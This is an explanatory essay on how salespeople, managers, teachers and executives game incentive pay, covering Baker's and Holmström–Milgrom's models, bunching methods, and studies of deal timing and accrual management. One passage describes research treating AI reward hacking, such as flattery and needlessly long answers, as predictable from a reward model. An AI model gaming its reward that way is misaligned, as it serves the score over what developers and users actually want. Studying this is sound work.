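# How salespeople, executives and teachers game incentive pay, and whether the contract predicts it

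## How incentive pay works and what counts as gaming it

Incentive pay depends on a measured result and not only on hours worked. Salespeople earn commissions on what they sell, executives earn bonuses on annual profit, and some school systems pay teachers partly by their pupils' test scores. The employer wants better work but pays for a number, and people can often raise the number without working better. Economists call this gaming. The management scholar Steven Kerr described it in 1975 in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, summarizes Kerr's argument as "you get what you pay for".

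Before signing a contract, an employer would like to know how people will game it. Developers train AI systems with a numerical reward, and some AI safety researchers similarly hope to predict from the reward how a system that seeks it will misbehave. Pay contracts are a good way to test whether such predictions work, since many people have worked under them and economists have studied the results for decades.

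### The five parts of a pay contract

Pay contracts differ a great deal in their wording, but five parts matter for gaming:

- The performance measure is the number on which pay depends, such as quarterly sales, annual profit or pupils' test scores.
- The payout schedule is the rule that turns the measure into money. The simplest is a straight line, for instance a salary plus 5% of sales. Other schedules have a threshold (a level at which pay begins or jumps), an accelerator (a level of sales above which the commission rate rises, with no lump sum attached) or a cap (a level above which pay stops rising).
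- The period is the stretch of time over which the employer adds up the measure. When it ends, the count goes back to zero.
- The target needs some rule or person to set it. A sales target for a fixed period is a quota. If the employer sets each quota from the last result, a good year makes the next year harder, and people may hold back for that reason. Economists call this the ratchet effect.
- Someone keeps the record. It may be an outside auditor, the finance department or the very person whose pay depends on it.

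A software salesperson might get a $2,000 bonus for selling at least $100,000 of software in a quarter. Her quota is 5% above last year's sales, and she enters the closing dates in the database herself. Each part of that contract gives her a different way to game it.

In the 1970s, James Mirrlees showed that a schedule with a single step, a fixed wage above some cutoff and a harsh penalty below it, can come very close to the ideal contract. His model assumed that a worker chooses how hard to work once and then waits for the result, but real workers watch their results come in. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a salesperson with a monthly bonus who is either far short of her target as the month ends or has already met it. In both cases, she may push possible sales into the next month to get a head start. Under a linear (straight-line) schedule,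 one more sale pays the same on every day and at every total, so she has no reason to wait. This is why Holmström calls linear schemes "robust to gaming".

Gibbons distinguishes gaming caused by the shape of the pay plan from gaming caused by the performance measure itself. A linear plan, which pays the same rate on every sale, removes the reason to move a sale from March to April, but it doesn't stop a salesperson from booking orders she knows the customer will return.

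### Extra effort, legal gaming and fraud

Incentive pay often gets people to do more of what the employer wants. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a car windshield installation firm that switched its workers from salaries to piece rates (a fixed sum per job). Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept workers who gained from it. Gibbons regards the case as an exception that supports Kerr's rule, because few jobs are as narrow and easy to check as fitting windshields.

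Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, define gaming as an agent's exploitation of an incentive scheme in ways that benefit him and harm the designer's goals. In the three forms they list, people move effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, use classification rules to look better than they are, or time their decisions to catch a temporarily high reward. All three can be legal. Gibbons mentions that division managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses required profit above the previous year's, shifted shipment dates and paid early for services they had not yet received, at some cost to the firm.

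Fraud involves a false record or a deceived person. At Sears, the American retailer, mechanics in the car-repair shops earned commissions based on the profit from the repairs that customers authorized, and some misled customers into paying for repairs they did not need. The repairs and the profits were real, but this was fraud because those mechanics deceived customers. Sears dropped the commission plan in 1992.

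*Compensation and employee misconduct* (2016), a book chapter on the pay of ordinary employees, draws finer distinctions than the one between legal gaming and fraud. It separates acts that break the law, acts that break the firm's own rules, acts that keep the rules but go against their spirit, and acts that go against accepted norms. Legality is also a poor guide to how much damage an act does. Moving a shipment by a week is legal but could cost a firm more than a small forgery.

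It is harder to distinguish gaming from effort. Offering a discount to win a customer who would otherwise have bought nothing is ordinary selling. If the customer was certain to order ten days later, in the next quarter, the same discount raises this quarter's sales but costs the firm money. Telling the two apart requires comparing what an action adds to the performance measure with what it adds for the employer.

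### Baker's model of a distorted measure

The economist George Baker built a model around this comparison, and Gibbons sets out a compact version of it. A worker can take several actions and chooses an amount $a_i$ of each. The employer gains $\sum f_i a_i$, so $f_i$ is the value to the employer of one unit of action $i$. No court could verify that value, so the contract bases pay on a performance measure. The measure equals $\sum g_i a_i$, where $g_i$ is the amount one unit of action $i$ adds to it. Pay is $s + b\sum g_i a_i$, where $s$ is the salary and $b$ is the bonus rate. The burden of effort on the worker is $\tfrac12\sum a_i^2$, so each further unit of an action is more tiresome than the one before. Luck also affects both totals, but the worker in this version does not mind risk, so luck does not affect the choice of actions.

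The worker picks the actions that maximize

$$s + b\sum g_i a_i - \tfrac12\sum a_i^2 .$$

One more unit of action $i$ brings in $b g_i$ of pay and costs $a_i$ of effort. The worker carries on until the two are equal, which gives

$$a_i = b\,g_i .$$

This result does not depend on $f_i$, the action's value to the employer. If an action has $f = 0$ and $g = 1$, the worker does $b$ units of it and collects $b^2$ in pay, while the employer gets nothing. That is pure gaming, and it grows with the bonus rate. The worker still does $b$ units when $f$ is below zero, as it was for Sears's needless repairs once customers and regulators found out.

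Now suppose the job consists of selling and after-sales service, which the employer values equally, but the measure counts only sales. In symbols, $f = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, 0)$. The worker sells an amount $b$ and provides no service, however high the bonus rate. With $b = 1$, sales are worth 1 and the effort costs ½, which leaves the two parties a surplus of ½. An employer who could dictate the actions would ask for one unit of each, worth 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. Half the possible surplus is lost because the measure omits service, even though all the worker's effort was useful.

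The opposite defect is a measure that counts too much. Let the actions be selling and padding (booking orders that customers will return), with $f = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$. The worker sells $b$ and pads $b$, and the surplus is $b - b^2$. At $b = 1$ the surplus is zero, because the cost of the effort equals the value of the real sales. The employer does best with $b = ½$, and even then half of the measured performance is padding.

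In the general case the surplus is $b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2$, and the rate that makes it as large as possible is

$$b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2},$$

where $f\cdot g$ is the sum of the products $f_i g_i$ and $|g|^2$ is the sum of the squares $g_i^2$. In words, the employer should pay a high rate when the actions that raise the measure are also the valuable ones, and a low rate when the worker can easily push the measure up by large amounts. Gibbons calls these two considerations alignment and scaling. If padding did as much harm as selling did good, so that $f = (1, -1)$ with $g = (1, 1)$, the best bonus rate would be zero.

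Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the lists $f$ and $g$, drawn as arrows. The angle is 45 degrees in the two examples. The surplus at the best rate is the squared cosine times the surplus of an employer who could dictate everything, so in both examples the surplus came out at one half.

Baker used the model to show that a performance measure should be judged by the actions it induces, and that it is a common mistake to judge it by how closely it has moved with the value of the firm. A division's profit and the company's share price can rise and fall together simply because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus on this year's profit still leads managers to neglect anything that would raise profit only in later years.

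### When measured and unmeasured work compete

In Baker's example, the worker neglects service with or without a bonus, because effort spent on one action does not make another more tiresome. In real jobs, tasks compete for the same hours. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model this competition and show that a bonus for one task can then harm another, which is known as the multitask problem. Their leading case is a proposal to pay teachers by test scores. Critics feared it would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favor of the basic skills on the test.

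Suppose that a school can measure the teaching of basic skills but not the teaching of higher-order thinking. The best rate of pay for basic skills is then proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}} .$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more basic teaching, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more higher-order teaching. $C_{12}$ is how much harder work on one makes work on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly higher-order teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The school should pay less for test scores than they are worth if the two kinds of teaching compete ($C_{12}$ is positive), and more if they help each other ($C_{12}$ is negative). When an hour spent on one is an hour lost to the other, and the school needs the teacher to do both, the best rate of pay for test scores is zero.

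Holmström and Milgrom consider a builder who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful or gives good advice, and a job done without care is worth nothing. They prove that the best linear contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. More generally, they advise weakening the incentive on any task as the competing tasks become harder to measure. An employer can also give the measurable work to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary.

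The theory depends heavily on the assumption that people will do a fair amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. If they would do nothing without a bonus, a flat salary would produce no care or advice either. Holmström and Milgrom's evidence is also indirect. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Both facts fit the theory, but they concern the contracts that firms choose and do not show what workers do under a badly chosen one.

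Ederer and colleagues study another remedy, which is to keep workers uncertain about which task will pay more. The employer sets two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and commits to picking one at random after the worker has chosen how to divide their time. A worker who dislikes risk will then spread effort across both tasks to be safe, but will also want higher pay for bearing the added risk.

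### How researchers detect hidden gaming

People who game a contract rarely report it, so researchers look for traces in the results, such as bunching, an unusually large number of results at or just past a level where the payout schedule changes. The method comes from the study of income tax. In *Bunching*, a review of the method, Kleven (2016) distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a schedule changes, from notches, where its level jumps. Caps and accelerators are kinks, while a lump-sum bonus at a quota is a notch.

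To measure bunching, a researcher draws a histogram of the results, leaves out a window around the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates what the results would have been without the threshold, and the amount by which the histogram rises above it counts as excess. A notch should also leave a gap just below the threshold, where the people who moved up would have been. In the simplest theory, an accelerator should not produce bunching. The reward for further output rises at the threshold, so people have reason either to stop well short of it or to go well past it.

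People do not always respond visibly where the rate in a schedule changes. Saez, in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching in American tax returns only at the first kink, where the tax rate on extra income rose from zero to 15%. The evidence at the other kinks was weak or absent.

Inferring the strength of the response from the height of a spike is harder still. Suppose 5% of salespeople land exactly on their quota. If 1% of all salespeople would otherwise have finished in each band of 1,000 dollars below it, the bunchers came from as far as 5,000 dollars away. If 2.5% would have finished in each band, they came from no more than 2,000 dollars away. Nobody can observe which is right, because the bunchers have left those bands. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that without some restriction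 on how people differ, the amount of bunching gives no information about how strongly they respond to tax rates. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, adds that even a clear spike may contain little information if most of it would have been there anyway, as might happen with a quota at a round number. Huang also shows that the usual error margins are unreliable when there are very few bunchers. If a sample contains none, the standard interval shrinks to a response of exactly zero, even when the true response is positive.

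Bunching also does not show how people reached the threshold. A salesperson just past her quota may have called on ten more customers in the last week, or she may have booked an order early that would otherwise have come next month. If sales jump at the end of each period and then fall below normal at the start of the next, she has probably changed the timing of orders, since sales to extra customers would not reduce later sales. Seasonal demand can produce the same pattern, so it helps to compare firms whose financial years end in different months.

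A third approach is to compare the measure that determines pay with another measure of the same work that doesn't. If pupils improve on the test that decides a teacher's bonus but not on another test of the same subject, they have probably learned the test more than the subject. Reported profits are usually compared with cash. The difference is accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting entries rather than cash received or paid, which managers can adjust more easily than they can find new customers. The second measure can also mislead, because it may cover different material or people may not try as hard on it.

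### What one could hope to read off a contract

Before anyone has worked under a contract, someone reading it might try to predict four things about gaming: where on the payout schedule it will happen, whether people will push the performance figure up or down, how much they will game it, and by what means. Each prediction requires different information, and a forecast can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

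Where gaming occurs depends mostly on the payout schedule. A person slightly short of a lump-sum bonus gains a lot from a small increase in measured performance, while a person far past a cap gains nothing. The direction of gaming depends on both the schedule and the measure, since the same salesperson may pull orders forward when she is near her quota and push them back when the quota is out of reach.

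The contract alone does not determine how much a worker games it. In Baker's model gaming is equally unpleasant for everyone, but Holmström notes that a worker may feel a moral dislike for manipulation. If this dislike makes any given amount of gaming $k$ times as unpleasant, the worker does $b g_i / k$ of it, so a person with $k = 4$ games a quarter as much as a person with $k = 1$ on an identical contract. The model also predicts how workers will game only from a list of actions that someone has to write, so it will omit returned orders if the employer has never thought of them.

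In the basic model that Holmström presents, the employer can use the contract alone to forecast what the worker will do, but only because the model assumes that both fully know each other's preferences and share the same beliefs about how effort turns into results. Ederer and colleagues start from the more realistic case in which the worker knows the job better than the employer does, and they note that this makes both the form and the extent of gaming harder to predict.

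The claim that one can calculate gaming in advance has returned with AI. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the models of Baker and of Holmström and Milgrom to AI systems. They argue that developers have an advantage over employers, because they can inspect the reward model, the program that scores a system's outputs in training. For each quality that the program scores they compute an index,

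$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda),$$

where $r_i$ is the weight of that quality in the score, $w_i$ is its weight in what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ is the extent to which the score, and not the developer's aim, drives the system's behavior. A quality that the program does not score gets only $1-\lambda$. Wang and Huang say that the index gives the direction and relative severity of the distortion before release. Their ranking of effort by $D_i$ holds only if the developer values the qualities equally and the system finds them equally easy to produce. Their examples, flattery and needlessly long answers, were also well known before anyone computed an index. And $\lambda$ is not in the reward model: to estimate it, Wang and Huang propose comparing how the system behaves with evaluation and without it, which requires a system that is already trained.

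## Salespeople who time deals around quotas

Sales contracts suit this kind of forecast because the employer writes the payout schedule as a table of rates, everybody knows when the period ends, and most plans contain steps. Steenburgh (2008), in *Effort or timing*, cites a survey in which 72% of firms paid their salespeople bonuses and 35% combined bonuses with commissions. Sales rise at the end of the period under such plans, but economists disagree about whether salespeople are selling more, as the employer wanted, or selling the same amount at a different time.

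### How a step changes the value of a deal

Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 5% on sales up to $1 million a quarter and 10% on anything above that. She has four deals of $500,000 each. Two customers would normally sign this quarter and two next quarter, but she could offer the second pair a discount to sign early.

| | Two deals in each quarter | All four in one quarter | All four in one quarter, with 20% off the two she moved |
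|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Commission at 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Commission at 10% | $0 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Total commission | $100,000 | $150,000 | $130,000 |
| Left for the firm | $1,900,000 | $1,850,000 | $1,670,000 |

Closing everything in one quarter earns her another $50,000, though the firm has sold nothing extra. With the discount, she still gains $30,000. The firm loses $200,000 in price and pays her that $30,000 in commission, leaving it $230,000 worse off. She could cut the price of the two moved deals by almost half and still come out ahead, because each dollar of discount costs her only 10 cents in commission.

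The same schedule can also reward delay. Suppose she has closed nothing this quarter and is sure of a $1 million order next quarter. A $500,000 deal that is ready now would earn her $25,000 this quarter or $50,000 next quarter. She earns more on average by waiting if the chance of losing the customer in the meantime is below one half.

With a lump-sum bonus, a salesperson just short of her quota gains the whole bonus by pulling one order forward. Once she has made the quota, or has no hope of making it, she does better to delay orders until the next period, as in Holmström's example. With an accelerator, a salesperson who has made her quota does better to pull orders forward, because she earns the higher rate on everything else she closes before the period ends.

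| Position near the end of the period | Lump-sum bonus only | Accelerator only |
|---|---|---|
| Level within reach | Pull deals forward | Pull deals forward |
| Level already passed | Push deals back | Pull deals forward, unless the next period promises a still higher rate |
| Level out of reach | Push deals back | Push deals back if the next period looks better |

Many plans combine the two, such as the one for small retail teams in *Kinks as Goals* (Kuhn and Yu, 2021). Others apply a higher rate to every sale in the period once the seller reaches a target, which makes the steps much larger. *Competition and Anomalies Redux* (2026) describes a 2017 contract between a manufacturer and its American car dealers. The monthly goal was the dealer's sales in the same month of the previous year. A dealer earned nothing per car below 95% of the goal, $100 per car from 95%, $200 from 100%, $500 from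 106% and $600 above 120%. If the goal was 100 cars, a dealer who sold 105 received $21,000 and one who sold 106 received $53,000. The 106th car raised the bonus by $32,000, which may well be more than the car's price.

Salespeople call holding back deals "sandbagging". *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) lists it among eight common categories of gaming, along with falsified data and invented customers.

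### Why effort looks like timing

A quota also changes how hard people work, at the same moments. Steenburgh illustrates this with a salesperson who can sell one unit in each of three months and earns a bonus for selling two. Each month she chooses her probability $\theta$ of making a sale, and the effort reduces her utility by $\theta^2/2$. The bonus adds $\Delta$ to her utility, where $\Delta$ is between 0 and 1.

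In the third month, she makes no effort if she has already sold two units, because she has earned the bonus, or if she has sold none, because she can no longer earn it. If she has sold one unit, she chooses $\theta = \Delta$. Anticipating this, in the second month she chooses $\theta = \Delta - \Delta^2/2$ if she made a sale in the first month and $\theta = \Delta^2/2$ if she did not. With $\Delta = 0.6$, for example, a salesperson who sells in the first month but not the second raises her effort from 0.42 in the second month to 0.6 in the third. If she sells in both months, her effort drops from 0.42 to zero.

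Under both explanations, sales in the last month of the period should be higher among people within reach of the bonus and lower among those who have already earned it or given up. Sales should fall below their usual level the next month only if salespeople pulled orders forward. Most of the evidence on timing depends on measuring that shortfall.

### Manufacturers' sales over the fiscal year

Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for evidence in the reported sales of American manufacturers that salespeople time deals around quotas. Many pay plans run over the firm's fiscal year (the twelve months covered by its annual accounts), so this timing should raise sales at the end of the year and lower them at the start of the next.

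To separate this pattern from seasonal demand, Oyer compared firms in the same industry with different fiscal years. Suppose one maker of office machines ends its fiscal year in December and another in June. If customers prefer to buy in December, both firms' sales will peak then. If pay plans cause the peak, the second firm's sales will peak in June. With enough firms of both kinds, a researcher can estimate the effects of the calendar and the fiscal year separately. The method assumes that both firms' customers buy at the same times of year. That assumption might fail if firms choose fiscal years to fit their own busy seasons.

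After adjusting for calendar seasonality, Oyer found that manufacturers sold more at the end of the fiscal year than in the middle, and less at the beginning. In the estimates Steenburgh reproduces for three industries, sales of office machines rose by 4.3% at the end of the year and fell by 4.4% at the start of the next. Sales of computers rose by 5.3% and fell by 6.4%, and sales of optical supplies rose by 6.2% and fell by 4.1%. The falls are about as large as the rises, which may mean that most of the extra sales would otherwise have been made in the following period. Oyer also found supporting evidence in how prices moved over the fiscal year and in differences between industries.

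This evidence is indirect because Oyer had company totals and did not see anyone's contract. Executives also have reasons to want a strong fourth quarter, and they can influence shipments and prices too. Company totals also hide some of the gaming. If half the sales staff move $1 million of orders up from January to December and the other half delay $1 million from December to January, the total does not change.

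### Software deals and their discounts

In *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, Larkin (2014) studied records of individual deals at a leading vendor of enterprise software, the large packages that companies buy to run their operations. Kwak, in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, describes the data as close to 8,000 deals that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. The average deal was worth around $350,000, and the average discount was over 30%.

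The vendor's commission rate rose very steeply with a salesperson's quarterly sales. *Paying $30,000 for a Gold Star*, Larkin's companion paper on the same kind of data, gives a representative schedule in which a $250,000 deal earns 2% ($5,000) if it is the salesperson's only sale of the quarter, but 24% ($60,000) if she already has more than $6 million of other sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (Froeb, 2013) gives slightly different steps, taken from an earlier draft: 2% at $100,000, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million. The same summary reports that 75% of sales closed on the last day of the quarter and 5% on the first day.

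For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned if it had closed a quarter earlier or later. He needed this calculation because a large number of deals on the last day of a quarter doesn't show who gained from the timing. The difference in earnings depends on the salesperson's other deals. The companion paper treats the timing of the largest deals as fixed, because it depends on the customer's budget, and examines when the salesperson would gain from closing the smaller ones.

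One salesperson whom Larkin interviewed expected a $1.2 million order in the first quarter of 2000, and the customer could not sign it sooner. That order would raise the commission rate on his other sales that quarter to 12%. He also had a $200,000 deal that he could close either that quarter or in the last quarter of 1999, when he had no other sales and would earn 2%. He would earn $4,000 on the deal by closing early and $24,000 by waiting, so he had a $20,000 incentive to delay. Another salesperson with a deal of the same size on the same date might have had an equally strong incentive to hurry, depending on their other sales.

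This variation let Larkin compare the discounts salespeople gave when they had more or less to gain from a deal's timing. They agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing the deal paid them more. Any of them could take 20% off a deal without asking a manager. Larkin estimates that the mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. According to Froeb's account of the earlier draft, the vendor spent about the same amount on sales commissions.

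Larkin ran several checks and found that price discrimination did not explain the low prices at the end of a quarter. Under price discrimination, the vendor would be making money from the pattern by charging impatient customers the full price and saving its discounts for those willing to wait. The study's design also counts against this explanation. A pricing policy should treat similar customers alike in a given quarter, and there is no obvious reason for it to depend on the commission position of the salesperson who serves them.

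Customers do delay purchases to get a lower price, though. *There must be a better way to sell software* (Schireson, 2011), a piece by a software executive, describes buyers who let a deal slip past the end of the quarter to find out whether the vendor will really refuse a lower price. A reader of Kwak's article who had spent 25 years in the industry objected that managers, under pressure to report good quarterly figures, approve most of the large discounts. In his experience, most salespeople are below quota in any given quarter and have no accelerator to aim for.

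Both accounts are plausible and may explain much of the last-day rush. They explain less well why the discount on a deal depends on the salesperson's own commission, or why anyone would push a deal into the next quarter when management wants it in this one. The second objection also fits some firms better than others. The vendor Larkin studied counted sales by the quarter, and its commission rates began to rise at a low level of sales.

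The 6% to 8% is the cost of the mispricing, not the net cost of the pay plan. Kwak notes that the plan might make people work harder, and cites Larkin's suggestion that it may attract overconfident salespeople who work for high rates they will probably never reach. Managers told Larkin they needed such schedules to retain their stars. Froeb suggests paying a flat commission and dividing the savings between the firm and its staff. Kwak expects experienced salespeople would see any such offer as a pay cut.

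The salesperson with the $200,000 deal closed it on the last day of fiscal 1999 and gave up the $20,000, contrary to what the commission schedule predicts. He was afraid of missing the cutoff for the vendor's "Sales Club", which inducted the top 10% of sellers each year and gave them a gold star on their business cards and a short trip, but no money. Larkin estimates that salespeople near the cutoff valued membership at $27,000 on average. An extra $10,000 of commission for waiting lowered their likelihood of closing a deal early by 13%, compared with more than 30% for salespeople who faced the same choice but were not close to winning the award. The commission schedule predicted fairly well which way salespeople would shift most deals, but anyone relying on it alone would have made systematic mistakes about those near the cutoff.

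### Office equipment and the case for effort

Steenburgh reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Oyer and Larkin. He studied a Fortune 500 manufacturer of office equipment whose products cost from under a thousand dollars to several hundred thousand. His data show the revenue and quotas of 2,570 salespeople for each month from January 1999 to December 2001. Their contract had a lump-sum bonus for each of the first three quarters, a larger one for the full year, a basic commission on all revenue and a higher commission on revenue above the annual quota. About half of their pay came from these incentives.

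Steenburgh used the sales of about 800 independent resellers of the same products to account for customers' buying habits. The resellers earned a flat commission, with a monthly bonus added in the final year, so they had no reason to concentrate their sales at the end of a quarter.

Steenburgh first averaged the data over each sales force, to see what a researcher without individual records would find. When the model included effects for only December and January, the January fall was larger than the December rise, which was not statistically significant. This resembles Oyer's pattern and suggests that the bonus only changed the timing of orders. When Steenburgh added effects for the ends of the other quarters, the December rise was large and the January fall was only 41% of it.

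The result changed because the first version had counted March, June and September as ordinary months. Bonuses raised sales in those months too, so the estimate of a normal month's sales was too high, at about $110,000 per person instead of $90,000. As a result, December's rise looked smaller and January's drop looked larger. Steenburgh argues that Oyer's estimates could have the same flaw, since Oyer could not see which firms paid bonuses during the year.

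The main analysis compares each salesperson's monthly sales with his or her own normal month, which averaged about $71,000. It groups people by how much of the annual quota they had reached by the end of November.

| Share of annual quota reached by the end of November | Change in December revenue | Change in January revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +$92,400 | −$9,600 |
| 92% to 100% | +$59,400 | −$11,300 |
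| 67% to 92% | +$80,500 | −$10,800 |
| 33% to 67% | +$49,000 | −$800 |
| 0% to 33% | +$22,600 | −$2,600 |
| Zero or below | −$25,800 | −$6,000 |

None of the January changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The average change, weighted by group size, is a rise of $62,000 in December and a fall of $6,300 in January, so about 10% of the December rise came from orders pulled forward. Steenburgh attributes the rest to effort. The rises at the ends of the other quarters are smaller, and no fall follows them.

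The schedule predicted some of this well. In December, people with no realistic chance of the annual bonus sold least, and those who had passed the annual quota and were earning the higher commission sold most. The schedule was a worse predictor of how people responded to the quarterly bonuses. It implied that salespeople who had made their quota by the second month of the quarter would relax in the third, but they increased their revenue by $38,700, more than any other group. They may have kept selling because they still had the annual quota ahead of them, or they may simply have been having a good quarter.

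The 10% figure may be too low. The uncertainty range for the January change runs from a gain of $300 to a loss of $12,300, which would be a fifth of the December rise. The results also differ between the six sales forces. Account managers, who sold the basic products, made up more than half of the staff. In the three groups of account managers closest to the quota or beyond it, revenue fell in January by between 16% and 28% of the December rise, and each fall is at least twice its standard deviation. Steenburgh's overall average gives a good deal of weight to the five smaller forces of specialists, and the estimates for those forces are much less precise.

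The test also checks for a drop in orders only in the month after the bonus. If a salesperson persuades a customer to buy in December instead of March, the test misses the drop in March and attributes the December order to effort.

### Why the studies disagree

Steenburgh suggests that customers prevented the gaming. The resellers' sales also peaked in the last month of each quarter and fell the month after, although the resellers had nothing to gain from that timing. Customers may have bought when they had money left in their budgets, and a salesperson who tried to move the order would have lost it. Managers also met each salesperson at least once a month to review every prospective sale, which would have made delays hard to hide. However, managers had no reason to stop early sales, so supervision cannot explain why Steenburgh found so few of them.

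The budget explanation is consistent with Larkin's evidence, since the $1.2 million software order was fixed for that reason. Software salespeople seem to have had more small deals they could move, and the freedom to pay for the move with the vendor's money. But Kwak's reader remarked that software companies have trained their customers over 30 years to wait for the end of the quarter. If sellers of office equipment had done the same, bonus plans would have partly caused the resellers' peaks, and Steenburgh would have removed some of the gaming from his results by subtracting them.

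The contracts were also very different. The salespeople Larkin studied could earn up to 12 times as much commission on a deal by closing it in the right quarter. At Steenburgh's firm, the annual quota mattered most, and moving an order from April to March didn't change the annual total. The firm's quarterly bonuses gave salespeople a weaker incentive to move orders between quarters.

The studies also measure different things. Steenburgh estimates how much of the rise in sales is real, using data that contain revenue but no discounts. Larkin estimates what the timing cost in lower prices, but not how much harder the accelerators made people work. A pay plan can raise sales through effort and waste money on discounts at the same time. This can't fully explain why their results differ, though. If the badly timed software deals carried an extra discount of 20%, they would have to make up 30%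 to 40% of the vendor's sales to cost it 6% to 8% of revenue, and timing on that scale would be hard to miss in Steenburgh's data.

The most likely explanation is that the two firms really did differ, and that the amount of gaming depends on how steep the schedule is and whether the salesperson controls the date and the price. The steepness is in the contract, but an analyst would have to learn about the salesperson's control from the sales staff or their customers. Oyer's averages across whole industries probably mix firms of both types. None of the three studies settles whether quotas are worth having, which also depends on what people would do without them. Stanford GSB (2011) reported that sales at another Fortune 500 company rose by $1 million a month after it abolished quotas.

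### Managers near their own quotas

Sales managers usually have quotas too, based on the combined sales of the people under them. They close few deals themselves, but they decide whom to keep and can adjust their subordinates' targets. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) examines whether managers use these powers to reach their own quotas. The data, from an online service that calculates sales pay, cover 7,492 managers and 61,092 immediate subordinates at 244 firms between 2008 and 2011.

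Managers and salespeople each beat their quotas by less than 5% nearly four times as often as they missed them by less than 5%. This might reflect honest effort in the final weeks, so Benson looked at two decisions that managers make.

The first is whether to dismiss a weak salesperson. A new recruit in business-to-business sales typically needs six to twelve months to become productive, so replacing a weak but experienced seller lowers sales now but raises them later. Suppose a manager has a quota of $10 million and her other staff will bring in $9.7 million. The weak seller would add $400,000 by the end of the year, while a better recruit would add only $100,000, so she makes her quota only if she keeps the weak seller. Keeping him has the same effect as pulling sales forward from next year, although she hasn't changed the timing of any order.

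The second decision is whether to lower a subordinate's quota. Someone far below target has little reason to close deals this year, and a lower target puts the bonus back within reach. Firms usually allow this only when the shortfall has a cause outside the salesperson's control, such as a bad territory. But a manager who needs the sales may also lower the quota of someone who has merely performed badly. Subordinates who expect quota cuts later start holding back effort and orders early in the year.

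Managers could have good reasons to keep a poor performer or adjust a quota, so Benson compared three groups of subordinates. In the first, the manager would make the quota only with the subordinate's sales. In the second, the manager would make it even without them, and in the third, the manager would miss it even with them. The manager has a special personal interest in the subordinate's sales only in the first group. From the differences between the groups, Benson estimates that this interest explains 13% to 15% of the cases in which managers kept poor performers or adjusted quotas.

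The other 85% or so had other causes, and Benson does not calculate what the distorted decisions cost the firms. In interviews, sales managers also described "taking a bath", the reverse of pulling sales forward. When their quota was out of reach but their job was safe, they took their losses all in one year, and this could include replacing weak staff.

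## Executives who shift profit between years to earn a bonus

A sales manager who makes a bad year worse to improve the next one has to give up real sales. Senior executives whose bonus depends on annual profit can get much the same result with accounting entries, because accounting rules give them some choice about which year to record a gain or cost in.

### How accruals move profit between years

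Suppose a company's customers owe it $100 million at the end of the year. Some will never pay, so the company has to estimate the loss and count it as a cost now. Estimating 2% instead of 3% reduces that cost from $3 million to $2 million, which raises this year's profit by $1 million. If 3% of the debt is never paid, the company has to record the other $1 million as a cost next year. It has moved $1 million of profit from next year to this year without changing how much cash it receives.

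Entries like this are accruals. Accounting rules dictate some of them, such as spreading the cost of a machine over its life and writing down stock that has lost value. Managers decide others. Healy's 1984 working paper, *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (published in a journal in 1985), mentions the choice of depreciation method and the timing of deliveries at the end of the year. Managers can also decide how much of a factory's overheads to add to the value of unsold stock. Overheads added this way do not reduce profit until the stock is sold.

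Healy splits reported profit $E$ into three parts:

$$E = C + NA + DA .$$

$C$ is cash from operations, $NA$ is nondiscretionary accruals (those the rules require), and $DA$ is discretionary accruals (those the manager chooses). The first two add up to what could be called unmanaged profit. Healy assumes that the manager can add or subtract at most $K$ in any year, and that discretionary accruals sum to zero over the manager's time at the firm, so every dollar added to one year's profit must be subtracted from another year's.

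### What the bonus formula predicts

The bonus contracts that Healy collected mostly had the same structure. In 1980, Standard Oil of California could set aside for bonuses 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital. Gulf Oil had a similar rule with a cap, since the bonus fund could not exceed 10% of the dividends paid to shareholders. In general, the bonus is

$$B = p \cdot \min\{U',\ \max\{E - L,\ 0\}\} ,$$

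where $L$ is the profit at which the bonus begins, $p$ is the share of further profit that goes into it, and $U'$ is the largest excess over $L$ that counts. The bonus stops rising when profit reaches $U = L + U'$.

An extra dollar of reported profit adds nothing to the manager's bonus below the threshold $L$, $p$ dollars between $L$ and the cap $U$, and nothing above $U$. Since the dollar has to come from another year, the manager should move it from a year in which it earns nothing to one in which it earns $p$. Healy therefore predicts that managers will report less profit when they are too far below $L$ to reach it, more when they are between $L$ and $U$, and less when they are above $U$.

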